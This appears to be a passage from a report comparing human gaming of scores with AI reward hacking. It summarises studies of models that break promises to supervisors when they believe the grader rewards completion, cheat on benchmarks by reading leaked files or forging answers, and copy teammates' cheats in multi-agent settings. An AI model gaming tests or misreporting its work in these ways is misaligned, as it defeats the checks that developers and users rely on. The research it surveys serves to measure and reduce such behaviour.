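*Coding or Cheating?* interprets its results as showing that models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them, and kept looking after the leaks were closed. If that is right, an AI system may keep trying to exploit a loophole after it has been fixed. By contrast, an insurer that fixes a loophole can expect most drivers to give up once they notice.

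Training may also produce something closer to an aim. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader, the software that scores the model, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

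| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version responded to its beliefs about the grader much as an employee responds to a bonus. Højmark and colleagues call this "reward-seeking" and distinguish it from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, whereas a model can hack a score out of habit, without knowing that a grader exists.

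How a developer trains a model can greatly affect how often it cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6 per cent of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by trial and error, cheated 13.9 per cent of the time. The survey warns against inferring a general trend from such comparisons.

The differences between companies' models are even larger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8 per cent. Nobody could have used evidence about human drivers to predict which of these models would cheat.

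### Who can search faster

An AI system can try many things in an hour, while a driver may need weeks to learn from her daily score how much one hard brake counts against her. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden word. Models often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had used it once almost always cheated again. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses coding agents to look for flaws in benchmarks. Luo and colleagues report that the system got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks.

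But designers can use the same speed, and Wang and colleagues built their system to help them. Developers can also log what an AI system does and run it again under changed conditions, while an insurer can't rerun a driver's month on the road. Luo and colleagues audited the records of 3,810 successful attempts, then repaired three tasks and let new agents try them. One early repair blocked the recorded route to a protected file but left a copy of the file elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. Luo and colleagues then removed the copy and tested again.

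*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a way for developers to probe a model during training and predict a rise in cheating about 40 training steps before it happens.

Luo and colleagues' figures for SWE-Bench Pro only partly fit the idea that faster search always leads to more gaming. If it did, newer and more capable models should cheat more. The percentages are shares of the tasks compared, all of which the model had passed.

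| Developer | Model, oldest first | Tasks compared | Confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The fall in cheating may not mean that the newest models are more honest. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to project histories and the internet, so the newest ones may have had fewer chances to cheat. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task it used to pass, which removes the task from the figures. That explains little of the fall among Anthropic's models, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67 per cent of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

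None of these studies gave people and AI systems the same task, score and loophole, so we can't tell from them whether AI systems game a score more than people do. Fable 5's 73 per cent can't be compared with the 4.2 per cent of paid walkers suspended in Coimbatore, because the walkers faced a different temptation and knew that researchers would check their pedometers.

### How cheating spreads between AI agents

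AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's trick can reach the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task if it could not be done. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

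| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network, none cheating | 2% |
| Six neighbours in a network, at least one cheating | 44% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw them went on to cheat. Detecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading while the cheating program stayed in the record.

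Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may work as permission, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why most of them copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

The last two rows of the table come from 12 networks of 256 agents. Vaid planted one cheater in each and left the programs unlabelled. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but stayed at 12 per cent where planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the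 new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

Honest work could not earn a pass in these experiments. In the small model of gaming, that is like making k so large that the whole rise in the score is fake. The results show how cheating spreads when honest work can't succeed, and cheating rates could be much lower on tasks that an agent can solve.

Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, an agent found a flaw in the checking software by itself, and the trick spread through a shared library (The Next Web, *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*).

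Some models resist cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, where they showed models ten programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat in training. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, then cheated in 85 per cent of its own programs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4 per cent. Resistance evidently depends on the version of the model and the kind of cheat, so it can't be predicted from the company alone.

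### Do people copy each other's tricks?

Vaid compares the agents with people, who break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. It is less clear whether sensor gaming spreads among people in this way. None of the studies of drivers, walkers and office staff discussed earlier measured this, although Tesla owners did post their methods online.

Vaid's agents could open a file that contained both the working cheat and the verdict on it. A driver usually sees only her own score, and office leaderboards show colleagues' results but not how they got them. A video that shows a trick and the higher score it earned is closer to what the agents had.

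An employer could measure how padding spreads using records like those of the Chinese company that fined staff for sending too few AI queries. The records would show whether an employee became more likely to start padding after a close colleague did. But colleagues share managers and deadlines, so two people may start in the same week for the same reason. Following employees who move between teams for reasons unrelated to padding would be more informative.

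### When a person delegates the gaming

A person can also use software agents to raise her score, as employees reportedly did when they left agents running to pad their AI use. Delegating the work removes much of the tedium that discourages gaming. An employee who has to make pointless queries to avoid a fine could have an agent send them while she does something else.

Delegation may also make people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reports to a simple program.

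| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could profit without stating the lie explicitly. The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, but the pattern held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead. A customer who tells an assistant to keep her wellness discount as high as possible is in a similar position, because she doesn't have to know whether it books her an exercise class or falsifies her activity log.

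In further experiments, people wrote instructions for either a human helper or a language model. When told to cheat fully, human helpers complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. The models complied about 60 to 95 per cent of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may refuse more often.

AI can weaken a proxy even when nobody lies. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool sent letters that matched the job advertisements more closely. A close match used to be a sign of a promising applicant, but its correlation with getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent after the tool arrived. Employers turned to applicants' work histories, which a writing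 tool cannot improve so easily.

### What carries over from people to AI

The proxies that are easiest to satisfy fail first, whether people or AI systems are responding to them. Tailored cover letters lost much of their value once software could write them, and coding agents with access to a project's history copied solutions from it.

AI systems should bunch at thresholds too, because a system that needs only a pass gains nothing by doing better. An agent told to meet a quota of 200 queries will probably stop at 200. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent that knew the first six characters of the right answer made up a number that produced a result starting with those six, and got credit.

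Other parallels are still conjecture. In the ratchet effect, people hold back today to get an easier target later, and none of these experiments tested whether AI systems do this. Fines and dismissal work on people who have money or a job to lose. An AI system has neither, so its developer would have to discourage gaming through training or close the loophole.

The claim that AI systems will game the same score more than people do is also untested. It is most plausible where the loophole is easy to find, the task is too hard to do honestly, and the system's training has rewarded looking for shortcuts. Even then, models differ so widely that developers have to test each new version.
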